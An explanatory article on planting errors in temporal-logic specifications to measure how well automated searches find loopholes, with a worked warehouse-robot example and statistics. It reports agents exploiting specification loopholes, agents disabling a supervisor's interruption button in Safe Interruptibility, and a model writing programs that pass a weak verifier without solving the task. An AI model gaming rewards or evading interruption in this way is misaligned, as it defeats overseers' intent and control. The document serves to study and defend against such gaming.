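# Planting known errors in formal specifications to measure how many loopholes automated search finds

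## Specifications, loopholes and mutation analysis

A formal specification states, in a notation with an exact meaning, which behaviours of a system count as success. Engineers write such specifications for programs, hardware and robots that learn their own behaviour. A computer can check a formal specification without guessing what its author meant, but the author may have written something slightly different from what they wanted. A *loophole* is a behaviour that the system can produce and that satisfies the specification but violates the author's intent. Several automated methods look for loopholes, but nobody knows how many they miss. One way to find out is to plant errors in copies of a specification that people already trust, run the search on the altered copies, and count how many of the planted errors it exposes. Software testers have done much the same with programs since the 1970s,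 and they call it mutation analysis.

### How a formula becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numbers (rewards), and training shifts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever brings in more reward. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, define each task by a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences of states. A labelling function attaches to every state the simple facts that hold in it, such as "the robot is in the green zone". One run of the robot therefore leaves behind a sequence of labels, which logicians call a trace, and a formula is either true or false of that trace. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time:

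- G p ("always") means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually") means that p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next") means that p holds at the very next step.
- p U q ("until") means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The original logic is defined over runs that never end, but training episodes do end, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a version for finite traces. In this version, X p is always false at the last step because there is no next step.

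A formula from the robot benchmark shows how the operators combine. With g, b, m and y for the green, blue, magenta and yellow zones, ¬g U ((b ∨ m) ∧ (¬g U y)) means that the robot must stay out of green until it reaches blue or magenta, and from there stay out of green until it reaches yellow. After reaching yellow, it may enter green freely. That may be fine, but if the author wanted green to be off limits for good, the formula is already wrong even though it looks right.

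The simplest scheme rewards the agent at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the formula. This reward depends on history, but standard learning methods assume that only the current state matters. For example, reaching the yellow zone earns a reward only if the robot went through blue first, yet the yellow zone looks the same in both cases. *Do It for HER* (2026) describes the usual fix. A translator turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the task is done, and the learner treats the environment state and the automaton state together as its current state. Standard methods then work because the state includes the relevant history.

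*RLAF* (2025) gives numbers for one such scheme, which it uses as a baseline. The task is a chain of subgoals, written as nested "eventually" operators. The agent loses 0.1 per step, receives 10 for finishing in a state that satisfies the formula, and gets a further reward for moving towards acceptance. Bacchiani lists systems that use the formula differently, some only to grade the finished policy and others to drive a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. Loopholes matter most when the formula is the source of the reward, since the agent is then rewarded for finding them.

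### A loophole in one line

Bacchiani's running example is a frozen lake, a small grid on which an agent must get from a start square to a goal square without falling into a hole. Two squares carry the labels *act* and *reset*, and the specification is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The formula requires that the agent reach the goal, that it never enter a hole, and that whenever *act* happens, *reset* happens then or later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves each. One passes through *act* and afterwards through *reset*. The other never passes through *act*, so the last clause is true only because nothing triggers it. Both routes satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same return.

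Whether the second route is a loophole depends on what the author intended, which the formula doesn't record. Suppose *act* stands for opening a valve and *reset* for closing it. If the author needed the valve open for a while but forgot to write that down, an agent that never opens it is exploiting a loophole. If the author only cared that nobody leaves the valve open, the second route is good behaviour. Bacchiani's term for the situation is vacuity, which is neutral between the two readings.

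The lake happens to make both routes equally long. If visiting the *act* square added four steps, at a penalty of 0.1 per step, skipping it would earn 0.4 more, and a competent learner would skip it every time.

### A search that finds nothing

Now suppose the author suspects something of this kind and runs an *adversarial search*, meaning any automated method that looks for unwanted behaviours a specification accepts. It might use a model checker (which explores every state of a finite model), a fuzzer (which feeds the system many semi-random inputs) or another learning agent. The search runs overnight and reports nothing.

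When an automated search finds no loopholes in a specification, either there are none or the search is too weak to reach them. The result looks the same in both cases, and running the same search for longer doesn't distinguish them if it never tries the right sort of behaviour. A model checker can tell them apart on models small enough to explore in full, but only if somebody has given it a formal description of what to look for.

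That condition is itself a problem, because to recognise a loophole, a search must be able to tell that a behaviour violates the intent, and the intent is in the author's head. Software testers have the same problem when they decide whether a program's output is correct, which they call the human oracle problem. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, a review of three decades of work, Jia and Harman write that this checking is often the most expensive part of testing.

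Planting errors addresses both difficulties. The experimenter starts from a trusted *reference specification* and uses it in place of the intent. For the frozen lake, it might be F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ F act ∧ G(act → F reset), which requires the agent to actually open the valve. Deleting the third clause gives the faulty formula from before, but now the experimenter knows that it contains a loophole. Any behaviour that satisfies the damaged copy but violates the reference counts as a find, with no human judgement needed. If the search reports nothing, it has missed the loophole. However, the reference may itself be wrong, and this method cannot detect errors in it.

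### Mutation analysis

The procedure comes from software testing. To find out how good a set of tests is, a tester takes a program that passes all of them and makes many copies, each with one small change. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produces it is a *mutation operator*, such as replacing "and" with "or", raising a constant by one, or swapping two variable names. The tester then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the tests have detected (or "killed") the mutant. Otherwise the mutant has survived, and the tester has found a mistake that the tests would miss.

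Specifications can be mutated just as programs can. In *On the Value of Fault Injection on the Modeling Level*, Aichernig mutates a specification for classifying triangles. The original answers "equilateral" if a = b and b = c. One mutant replaces a = b with a = a, which is always true, so it classifies a triangle with sides 1, 2 and 2 as equilateral. Those three lengths are therefore a test that exposes the error. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of faults but never their absence. Aichernig argues in reply that testing can show the absence of faults that testers know to expect. This is a much weaker claim than correctness, and it depends on which faults are on the testers' list.

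No test can detect an *equivalent mutant*, one whose change makes no difference to what the original means. In LTL, replacing F goal with F F goal produces one, since "eventually eventually" means the same as "eventually". For programs, no algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, and people end up inspecting the surviving mutants by hand. For LTL, an algorithm can decide whether two formulas accept the same traces. However, a mutant that isn't equivalent may still open no loophole. If the grid has no holes, deleting G ¬hole changes the formula but opens no loophole, since the agent has nothing to fall into. Bacchiani raises the same concern about clauses whose removal makes no difference in a given environment.

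Counting equivalent mutants against the tests would be unfair, so *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance* (DeMillo, 1980) defined the *mutation score* as the number of detected mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. The counterpart for loophole searches is the *detection rate*, the share of mutants with a reachable loophole in which the search finds one.

### Two assumptions

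Two assumptions justify measuring how well tests catch artificial one-character mistakes, and both go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The first is the *competent programmer hypothesis* that professional programmers, in the 1978 wording, "create programs that are close to being correct". If so, small changes to a correct program should resemble the mistakes people really make. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) put this more exactly in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Mutation analysis aims to show that a program that passes its tests is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer wrote it. This is weaker than showing that the program is correct, which ordinary testing cannot do.

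The competent programmer hypothesis is an assumption. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 1978 paper gave no proof, and that two early studies of real faults disagreed, with about 20% of the faults being simple in one and about 85% in the other. Whether people who write specifications are "competent" in the required sense is a separate question. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed learners and researchers about LTL and found that the most common source of errors was turning an English sentence into a formula, which is the step where loopholes get in.

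The second assumption is the *coupling effect*, that tests which catch all the simple errors will also catch most of the complicated ones. If it holds, a tester can work with single small changes and ignore the huge number of combinations. This assumption has better support than the first, because Budd and colleagues proved it for decision tables, a restricted class of programs. A decision table is a list of rules, each pairing a pattern of yes, no and don't-care conditions with some actions. The mutants change a single don't-care into a yes or a no. Under a few restrictions, a test set that distinguishes the table from all these mutants also distinguishes it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One restriction is that no two rules share the same actions. Without it the result fails, and the paper gives two tables that disagree on an input even though a test set that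 eliminates every mutant can't distinguish them.

The evidence for real programs is experimental. DeMillo reports work on six Cobol programs of 100 to 700 lines. The experimenters built tests that detected every non-equivalent simple mutant of each program, then ran them on 50,000 random pairs of simple mutants per program. The tests missed only 7 genuine errors among the 300,000 pairs. Pairs of related changes were harder to detect. The tests missed 23 of 60,000, including 19 in a single program. Jia and Harman describe a similar result by Jeff Offutt, whose tests for single mutants caught over 99% of double and triple mutants, though in very small programs.

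Offutt distinguished the claim that complex *mutants* are coupled to simple mutants from the claim that complex *faults* are coupled to simple faults. All of these experiments test the claim about mutants. A pair of random edits counts as a complex mutant, but it need not resemble the tangled errors a person makes after misunderstanding the task.

For specifications, part of the coupling effect follows from the definitions. Suppose a reference joins several clauses with "and", and a search finds a behaviour that exposes the deletion of one clause. That behaviour satisfies all the other clauses. If a second clause is also deleted, the behaviour still satisfies the remaining clauses and still violates the reference, so it exposes the double error too. This argument covers only deletions, because a second edit that tightens the formula elsewhere may rule the behaviour out. It also assumes that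 the experimenter keeps the behaviours already found and tries them again. A learning agent that starts afresh on the formula with both errors may explore different behaviours, and the definitions do not guarantee what it will find.

### Which text carries the error

People use mutation with specifications for several similar-sounding purposes. It helps to distinguish them by which text the experimenter changes and what a missed change reveals.

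To grade a *search*, the experimenter plants the error in the specification and uses the reference to judge the results. Any reachable loophole that the search misses counts as a failure of the search. Mutants that only tighten the reference are not useful here, because they accept nothing that the reference rejects and so contain no loophole.

To test a specification, the experimenter plants an error in the program and leaves the specification unchanged. For example, a sorting routine's specification might require the output to be in ascending order but not require it to contain the same numbers as the input. If the routine is changed to always return a list of zeros, it still meets the specification. This shows a gap in the specification but is not evidence about how well any search works. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this method for Dafny, a programming language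 whose verifier proves that code meets its specification.

In another method, the experimenter leaves the program unchanged, makes the specification stricter and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, the original specification required less than the program delivers, and its author may want to tighten it. IronSpec, an earlier tool for Dafny that Amaral and colleagues compare with their own, works this way. Bacchiani applies the same idea to single runs of a trained agent. Making *reset* impossible turns the last clause of the frozen-lake formula into G ¬act. The route through *act* fails this stricter formula, but the route that avoids *act* satisfies both formulas, so the reset clause had no effect on that route.

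## The procedure worked through on a robot task

To grade a search, an experimenter needs a reference specification, a set of mutants, an environment for the robot to act in, and a rule for what counts as a find. The robot and experiment described here are hypothetical, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand.

### Six planted errors

A warehouse robot has to take a parcel to a delivery bay. Four labels describe its situation: h (the robot is in the zone where people work), d (the parcel is in the bay), b (the battery is low) and c (the robot is charging). The reference specification, φ, is

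G¬h ∧ F d ∧ G(b → F c).

In words, the robot must never enter the human zone, must eventually deliver, and must charge, now or later, whenever its battery is low.

The warehouse is a grid. The robot starts outside the human zone with a full battery. The shortest route to the bay cuts through the zone and takes 8 moves, while going round takes 12. The low-battery light comes on after 10 moves, and a trip to the charger adds 4 moves. An episode ends when the robot delivers, or after 30 moves if it never does. Three runs are enough to follow the example:

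- The careful run goes round the zone, charges once the light comes on, and delivers after 16 moves. It satisfies φ.
- The flat-battery run goes round the zone but ignores the light, and delivers after 12 moves. It violates the battery rule.
- The shortcut goes through the zone and delivers after 8 moves, before the light comes on. It violates G¬h.

Now the experimenter plants six errors, one per mutant.

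| Planted error | Resulting specification | What it newly admits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete G¬h | F d ∧ G(b → F c) | The shortcut |
| Change G¬h to F¬h | F¬h ∧ F d ∧ G(b → F c) | The shortcut |
| Turn b → F c into its converse | G¬h ∧ F d ∧ G(F c → b) | The flat-battery run |
| Drop the G before the battery rule | G¬h ∧ F d ∧ (b → F c) | The flat-battery run |
| Change F d to G d | G¬h ∧ G d ∧ G(b → F c) | Nothing |
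| Delete the battery rule | G¬h ∧ F d | The flat-battery run, if the battery can run low |

F¬h only requires the robot to be outside the human zone at some moment. The robot starts outside, so the clause is already true and nothing it does later can make the clause false. In this warehouse, the edit has the same effect as deleting the clause, although the two formulas mean different things.

The converse, G(F c → b), requires that, at every moment, if the robot charges then or later, its battery is already low. The robot starts with a full battery, so any later visit to the charger breaks the rule at the first step. This mutant therefore rejects the careful run and accepts only runs that never charge. Since the way round takes 12 moves and the light comes on after 10, every run it accepts violates φ.

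Without its G, the battery rule applies only to the first step. The battery is full at that point, so the rule is satisfied whatever happens afterwards.

G d requires the parcel to be in the bay at every step, including the first. Any run that satisfies G d also satisfies F d, so replacing F d with G d only makes the specification stricter and opens no loophole. Here the edited specification accepts no run, because the parcel starts outside the bay. This is a different kind of mistake from a loophole, and an engineer would notice it quickly.

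The effect of deleting the battery rule depends on the warehouse. If the robot had a bigger battery whose light came on only after 40 moves, the light would never come on, because episodes end after 30. Deleting the rule would then allow no new behavior, and neither would the other two edits to it. A detection rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the specification.

### Which mutants count

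The mutant φ′ counts in the denominator of the detection rate only if the robot can produce a trace that satisfies φ′ and violates φ.

When the environment is a finite model, a model checker can decide which mutants qualify by checking whether every run of the robot that satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ. If not, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a loophole. If so, the experimenter drops the mutant from the denominator. The checker turns "φ′ and not φ" into an automaton and runs it in step with the warehouse, looking for an episode that ends in an accepting state. For the mutant without G¬h, the automaton has to track whether the robot has been in the zone, whether it has delivered, and whether a low battery still needs charging, which makes 8 combinations. With 100 squares, 31 battery readings and 31 clock values, there are at most 768,800 cases to visit, which a laptop can handle.

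Suppose the experimenter makes 40 mutants of φ. Comparing the formulas alone, without a model of the warehouse, removes 6 that are equivalent to φ or stricter than it. The model checker removes another 6 that are looser than φ but permit nothing new that the robot can do. That leaves 28 with a reachable loophole. If the search under test finds a loophole in 21 of them, its detection rate is 21/28, or 75%. Dividing by all 40 would give 52.5%, because it would count the 12 mutants with no reachable loophole as misses.

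Software testers apply similar filters. In *Mutation Testing for Temporal Alloy Models*, Jovanovic and Sullivan mutate designs written in Alloy, a modelling language that now includes LTL, and use a solver to check whether the original and the mutant can ever differ in truth value. On average, 62.6% of the mutants that changed something temporal were not equivalent to the original, compared with 71.3% of the others. The largest design took about 16 minutes for 686 mutants. Their check runs in both directions, because a test suite should notice when a formula has become too strict or too loose. A loophole count only needs to check whether the formula has become looser. The mutant with G d passes the two-way check, but it has no loophole for a search to find.

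The restriction to what the robot can do also has a precedent. In *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023) plant faults in models of cars and aircraft and measure how well a test suite exercises one property. They count a mutant only if it can affect whether the property holds, and treat it as detected only if a test makes it violate the property.

### When the simulator is too large

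A realistic simulator has continuous motion, friction and perhaps camera images, and no model checker can visit all its states. The logical comparison doesn't involve the environment, so the experimenter can still use it to remove the 6 mutants that are equivalent or stricter, which leaves 34. The search finds loopholes in 21 of these. The experimenter can't tell whether each of the other 13 has a loophole that the search missed or has none, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 62% (21/34) to 100%.

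A second search can narrow the range. It gets φ as well as φ′ and looks directly for traces that satisfy one and violate the other. If it finds loopholes in 4 of the 13, the denominator is at least 25 and the rate is at most 84%. The remaining 9 are still ambiguous. Dropping them and reporting 84% could overstate the rate, because any loopholes among them were too hard for both searches to find.

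The experimenter could also model-check a simplified warehouse, but the result may not carry over to the real one. A coarse grid can contain loopholes that the real robot is too wide to exploit, and it leaves out any that depend on, say, skidding. A smaller difficulty is that, in a random environment, the experimenter has to decide whether to count loopholes that are reachable but very unlikely, such as one that needs a one-in-a-billion sequence of wheel slips. It is sensible to fix a minimum probability before running the search.

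### What the search may know

The search under test must not see φ. If an experimenter gives a model checker the target "φ′ and not φ" on the small warehouse, it finds all 28 loopholes and scores 100%, because the experimenter used the same query to count the loopholes. In a real audit, only the possibly faulty specification exists, so nobody can search for behaviours that violate the correct one.

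*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) shows how much the reference helps. The experimenters took 64 requirements for a dialysis machine and wrote a faulty version of each, with a changed threshold, a weakened trigger or a wrong control action. They translated each faulty requirement into logic automatically and put it back among the 63 correct ones. Their tool detected 63 of the 64 faults, all by comparing the damaged version with the original. It would have detected none without the original, because all 64 damaged sets were still consistent and a check for contradictions found nothing.

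A reinforcement learner gives a fairer test because it is rewarded for satisfying φ′ and has no access to φ. The RLAF baseline gives a reward of 10 for satisfying the formula and minus 0.1 per move. With these rewards and G¬h deleted, the shortcut earns 9.2 and the careful run 8.4, so a competent learner takes the shortcut. With the battery rule deleted or its G dropped, the flat-battery run earns 8.8, which is also more than the careful run's 8.4. Under the converse, the careful run doesn't earn the 10.

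In this layout, the learner benefits from every loophole. Suppose the human zone is instead in a side aisle that is not on the route to anything. Deleting G¬h still allows a run that passes through the zone before delivering, so the model checker still counts the mutant. But the detour takes extra moves, so a well-trained learner avoids it, and more training only makes the detour less likely. The mutant therefore counts as a miss in the detection rate.

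That miss is harmless if the same kind of learner will later train on the same specification in the same warehouse, because it won't take a loophole that lowers its reward. But the loophole may become the better option if somebody moves a shelf, changes the step penalty or gives the specification to a planner that minimises something else. It seems best to report two rates, one for all reachable loopholes and one for those that score higher than the intended behaviour under the reward in use.

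Without a step penalty, the learner's position is worse. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) describes the usual aim, which is to maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. Under that aim, all runs that satisfy φ′ are equally good. Bacchiani proves that if an edit only loosens the text, so that every run satisfying φ also satisfies φ′, then any policy that satisfies φ with certainty also satisfies φ′ with certainty. Such a policy is therefore optimal under both formulas. The result also covers the common practice of giving the learner extra reward for getting closer to acceptance. In the version Bacchiani uses, the extra rewards cancel from step to step, leaving only a term for the start and a term for the end, so the total still depends only on the probability of success.

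Bacchiani takes this as a warning about experiments that weaken a clause, retrain and compare. The same point matters for grading a search, because a perfect learner can train on a mutant, settle on exactly the behavior the author intended, and never show the loophole.

A learner's choice among the tied behaviours depends on chance and on the training method. On the frozen lake, where the route through the valve-like *act* square and the route around it are equally long, Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each reward scheme. For each agent, the audit measured the share of successful runs in which the reset clause had no effect. Among agents rewarded only at the end, this share was on average 0.24 higher than among equally successful policies (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33). Among agents given the extra rewards, it was 0.17 lower. So if the intended task had required an open valve, training with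 only the final reward would have exposed the loophole more often than training with the extra rewards.

The theorem does not apply in two cases. One is a mutant that rejects the intended behaviour, like the converse of the battery rule. Bacchiani trained two groups of 50 agents on mutually exclusive objectives, one requiring the *act* square and the other forbidding it, and every agent learned its own group's objective. A learner will do well on mutants like this, so it will look better when tested on a set with many converses than on one made up mostly of deletions.

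The other exit applies when no policy can satisfy φ with certainty. One of Bacchiani's test environments, Safe Interruptibility, comes from a published set of small safety problems. A supervisor's interruption sometimes stops the agent before it reaches the goal, and a button disables the interruption. The audit formula is F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, and no policy can satisfy it more than half the time. Nobody planted an error here, but the environment's own reward roughly stands in for the formula with its second clause deleted, because it favours pressing the button. With that reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button, while the agents trained on the full formula never did.

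*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports unplanted loopholes outside robotics, exploited by a model that earned reward when a verifier accepted its programs. The formal specification for one problem, Cowbell Packing, required only that the returned value be non-negative, and the model wrote a program that met this requirement without solving the problem. In another problem, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program bypassed the work it was supposed to do. Finding these loopholes did not require a search with inside knowledge, since exploiting them was the easy way to earn reward.

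A search that reads the text of the specification, such as a language model asked to find flaws, may also learn about φ from how the text looks. F¬h is an odd requirement for a robot, and a reader who knows the usual idioms will guess that the original had a G. *claimcheck* (2026), a benchmark of 3,234 pairs of a plain-language requirement and a formal text, addresses a related weakness in tests of whether the two texts agree. Most such benchmarks make their disagreeing pairs by damaging correct ones, so a judge could ignore the meaning, approve whatever looks untouched, and get every agreeing pair right. *claimcheck* therefore includes rewrites that change the formal text but keep its meaning. The robot example could include similar rewrites, such as ¬F h in place of G¬h, or G(¬b ∨ F c) in place of the battery rule. If a search raises as many alarms over these as over real mutants, it is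 reacting to how the text looks.

### The reference as judge

The search has no access to φ, but φ still determines which of its traces are loopholes. This means no one has to look at a trace and realise that something is wrong with it, as a person must in a real audit.

A fuzzer might drive the robot at random and store a million runs, three of which satisfy φ′ and pass through the human zone. A script that checks the runs against φ would pick out those three in seconds, and the fuzzer would get credit for finding the loophole. An engineer in a real audit would have the million runs but no such script. For the score to be meaningful, the experimenter should therefore limit how many runs the search may submit for each mutant, perhaps to five, and use φ to judge only those. A learner that found a loophole by chance early in training and then abandoned it would get credit only if it submitted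 that run.

Even with five traces, the person may not see the problem. If a reviewer recognises a loophole four times out of five (an assumed figure) and the search finds 75% of loopholes, the audit catches 60%. Measuring how often reviewers miss loopholes needs its own experiment. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe a similar one in *Eventually, Understanding*. Their tool starts from several candidate formulas for an English sentence, picks traces that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks a person whether each trace fits the sentence. People with essentially no knowledge of LTL made a median of 13 such judgements to work through nine candidates, and a median of 8 for three candidates. These counts are an encouraging sign that judging traces doesn't take much labour. But the tool can pick informative traces because it has several formulas to compare, while an auditor with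 only φ′ has to read whatever the search finds.

### An interval for the detection rate

A rate of 21 out of 28 comes with sampling error. If the 28 mutants are a random sample from the many that the experimenter could have made, a second sample would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, collects every true rate p that could plausibly have produced the result. With 28 independent mutants, the observed share scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/28), and the 95% interval keeps each p for which the observed 75% lies within 1.96 standard deviations. Solving for the two ends gives

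(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ = 0.75, n = 28 and z = 1.96. This comes to (0.819 ± 0.174)/1.137, or about 57% to 87%. The simpler textbook formula gives 59% to 91% here. It breaks down at the extremes, though, and would put no uncertainty at all on a search that found 28 out of 28. Wilson's method gives 88% to 100% for that result.

So after 40 mutants, the experimenter can estimate that the search finds between a little over half and nearly nine tenths of such loopholes. This range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the mutants as independent and they aren't. In the warehouse with the small battery, five of the six planted errors open a loophole, but they open only two different loopholes. A search that finds the shortcut in one mutant will very probably find it in the other mutant that allows it, so the five results carry about as much information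 as two independent ones.

Suppose the 28 mutants fall into four groups of seven, each group shares one loophole, and the search found three of the four. The score is still 21 out of 28, but the search has succeeded in only three of four independent tries, and the Wilson interval for that runs from 30% to 95%. Real mutants will usually fall between this case and full independence. Statisticians adjust for clustered samples by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of seven and a correlation of 0.3, the 28 mutants give as much information as 10 independent ones, and the interval is roughly 44% to 92%.

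Overlap on this scale is normal. In *Mutation Operators for Specifications*, Black, Okun and Yesha mutated temporal-logic descriptions of three small systems and had a model checker produce a counterexample for each mutant that the system violated. For a cruise control, removing duplicates and mutants that were still true of the system cut 879 mutants to 116, which yielded 24 different counterexamples. For a model of a processor's stack, 924 mutants fell to 81, which yielded 9. They leave duplicates out of their denominator. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning, which have 4,526 places where a mutation could weaken or strengthen something. At 3,482 of them, the screen flagged the resulting mutant as colliding with a mutant from another place in the same formula. Only 631 passed all the syntactic checks.

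Removing duplicates helps, but two mutants of one clause can be different formulas and still share a loophole, as F¬h and the outright deletion do. A better precaution is to calculate the interval by resampling whole clauses or specifications instead of single mutants. Three clauses are too few for this, which is a reason to draw mutants from more specifications. Forty mutants from twenty specifications give more information about a search than forty from one. The interval applies to the mutants that these operators would make of similar specifications, and whether people make the same errors is a separate question.

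### Budget and seeds

A detection rate depends on the search method and its budget. Suppose a random search hits one loophole in one run out of a thousand and another in one run out of ten million. With 100 runs, it has about a 10% chance of finding the first. With 10,000 runs, it is almost certain to find the first but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the second, and ten times as many runs would raise that chance to only 1%. A detection rate that has stopped rising therefore doesn't show that no loopholes remain, and a different kind of search may find more. Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, computed test strategies for a satellite component from its LTL specification. Adding these to random tests raised the share of planted faults detected, because the strategies triggered behaviours that need complicated input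 sequences, which random testing is unlikely to produce.

A learner may also fail to learn the task. In one of Bacchiani's grid tasks, agents with a reward only at the end never learned to satisfy the formula in any of 28 training runs, even with two million episodes. With the extra rewards for progress, all 28 succeeded. An agent that can't satisfy φ′ can't exploit a loophole in φ′, so its failure to find one reflects the training method. The experimenter should therefore report for how many mutants the learner earned the reward at all.

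Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can end in different behaviour. If one run has a 30% chance of exposing a given loophole, five runs together have an 83% chance and ten have a 97% chance. An experimenter could count the loophole as found when a single run exposes it, or when at least one of ten runs does, and the same learner scores much better under the second rule. Either rule is acceptable, but the experimenter has to fix the number of seeds beforehand and give every competing search the same total budget. Adding seeds will not help find a loophole that lowers reward, because the chance per run is close to zero and trained agents move further away from it.

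One trace that satisfies φ′ and violates φ is enough to confirm a loophole, without any statistical test, so randomness affects only the misses. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) considers what it means to detect a faulty training setup when training itself is random, and one of its answers is a statistical test on the rewards of several agents.

### What others have mutated

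A limited literature search found no published study that plants errors in a learning agent's specifications and then measures how well a search finds the resulting loopholes. This applies to specifications written in LTL, signal temporal logic (a relative of LTL for continuous signals) and reward machines (automata that give reward as a task progresses). It also applies to searches by both learners and falsifiers, which are tools that look for inputs that make a system violate its specification. Researchers have done most parts of the procedure separately.

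Some studies mutate the system. Bartocci et al. and Bloem et al. do this to grade tests, while *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg et al., 2023) does it to grade the specification. It requires a usable mutant to have at least one trace that the original system lacks, which mirrors the condition on φ′. For reinforcement learning, *muPRL* (2024) mutates the training setup, for example by making the reward sparse, changing its scale or cutting the number of episodes. It derives these changes from a catalogue of 48 types of real fault, but none of them changes a logical formula.

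Other work mutates formulas for different purposes. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) alters a requirement that a recorded run has failed, to find which part is responsible. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) describes earlier work by González, Cristiá and Luna, who mutated formulas with time limits to find errors in models of real-time systems. Jovanovic and Sullivan score test suites on their mutants, but a test suite is a fixed list of examples with known answers, so it involves no search.

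Bacchiani comes closest, using weakened and strengthened clauses, trained agents, and environments small enough to solve exactly. The audit measures the role a clause played in an agent's success, but it doesn't count the loopholes found and missed. Since the code is public and every environment is finite, someone could add that count by checking each weakened formula against the original and then looking at what the agents did.

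## Error seeding and the estimate of what remains undetected

A detection rate of 75% describes how well a search performs, but an engineer about to train a robot on the warehouse specification φ also wants to know how many loopholes φ still contains, including those nobody planted. According to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*, a testing company's introduction to the subject, in 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a method for answering the same question about programs. The tester plants known errors in a program and uses the share that testing finds to help estimate how many of the program's own errors remain.

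Testers call this error seeding. It is similar to mutation analysis, but it estimates how many errors remain in the program, whereas a mutation score measures the quality of the tests. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a guide by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky for the US National Bureau of Standards, treats the two separately.

### Mills's estimator

The tester plants S errors without informing the people who do the testing. They find s of the planted errors and n native ones. If they found the same share of each kind, then n/N = s/S, where N is the unknown number of native errors, and so

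N = n·S/s.

In the robot example, the search found 21 of 28 planted loopholes. Suppose the same search, run on φ itself, finds 6 loopholes that nobody planted. In one of them, the robot touches the charger for a single step, which satisfies F c but leaves the battery nearly empty. The estimated total is 6 × 28/21 = 8 native loopholes, which leaves 2 undetected.

Even if the planted and native loopholes are equally easy to find, the estimate of 2 remaining loopholes is rough. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. The search found 27 of the 28 planted and N native loopholes. If all of them were equally likely to be found, the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance that exactly 6 of the 27 are native. Keeping every N for which the chance of 6 or fewer and the chance of 6 or more are both at least 2.5% gives a range from 6 to 15,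 so between 0 and 9 native loopholes may remain undetected. The range would be wider if several planted errors shared one loophole.

Mills's formula is misleading when the search finds every planted error, because it then implies that no native errors remain. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* points out that a tester could plant one error, find it and declare the program clean. Mills therefore added a test of the claim that a program has at most N native errors. The tester plants M errors and searches until all of them are found. If the search has found more than N native errors by then, the claim is false.

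Suppose a tester plants M errors in a specification to test the claim that it contains at most N native errors. The tester searches until all the planted errors are found, and rejects the claim if more than N native errors turn up along the way. If there are in fact N + 1 native errors, and all errors are equally easy to find, the search exposes the false claim whenever the last error to be found would be a planted one, which has probability M/(M + N + 1). This probability is the tester's confidence in a claim that survives the search. For a claim of no native errors, one planted error gives a confidence of only 1/2, while 19 give 95%. For a claim of at most two native errors, the tester needs 57 planted errors to reach 95%.

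### What if real loopholes are harder to find?

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of course notes, makes the whole inference conditional on the planted faults being representative of actual ones. To see how much depends on this condition, let r be how easy native loopholes are to find relative to planted ones. The estimate becomes

N = n·S/(r·s).

If the search is half as likely to find a real loophole as a planted one, r is 1/2 and the estimated total is 16, so 10 real loopholes remain undetected instead of 2. If it is a tenth as likely, the estimated total is 80. The experiment gives no information about r, because each possible number of real loopholes fits the data for some value of r.

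The search found 6 native loopholes, so the estimate of 8 can be too high by at most 2, but it can be too low by any amount.

There is reason to expect r to be below 1, because φ's author has already read it and perhaps corrected it several times. Any native loopholes are ones the author missed, whereas the planted errors have had no such review. An experimenter could try to plant only errors that a careful author would miss, but it is hard to make many of these without already knowing what careful authors miss.

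How the experiment judges its results also affects r. Native loopholes satisfy φ, so only a person can recognise them. If reviewers recognise four out of five, r is 0.8 and the estimate rises from 8 to 10, even if the planted errors imitate real ones perfectly. Search effort may also differ, because each planted loophole got a whole run on its own mutant, while all the native loopholes shared the runs on φ.

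### Two searches and no planting

Two searches of the same specification, without planted errors, can give an estimate of how many loopholes remain undetected. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the marked animals turn up in a second catch.

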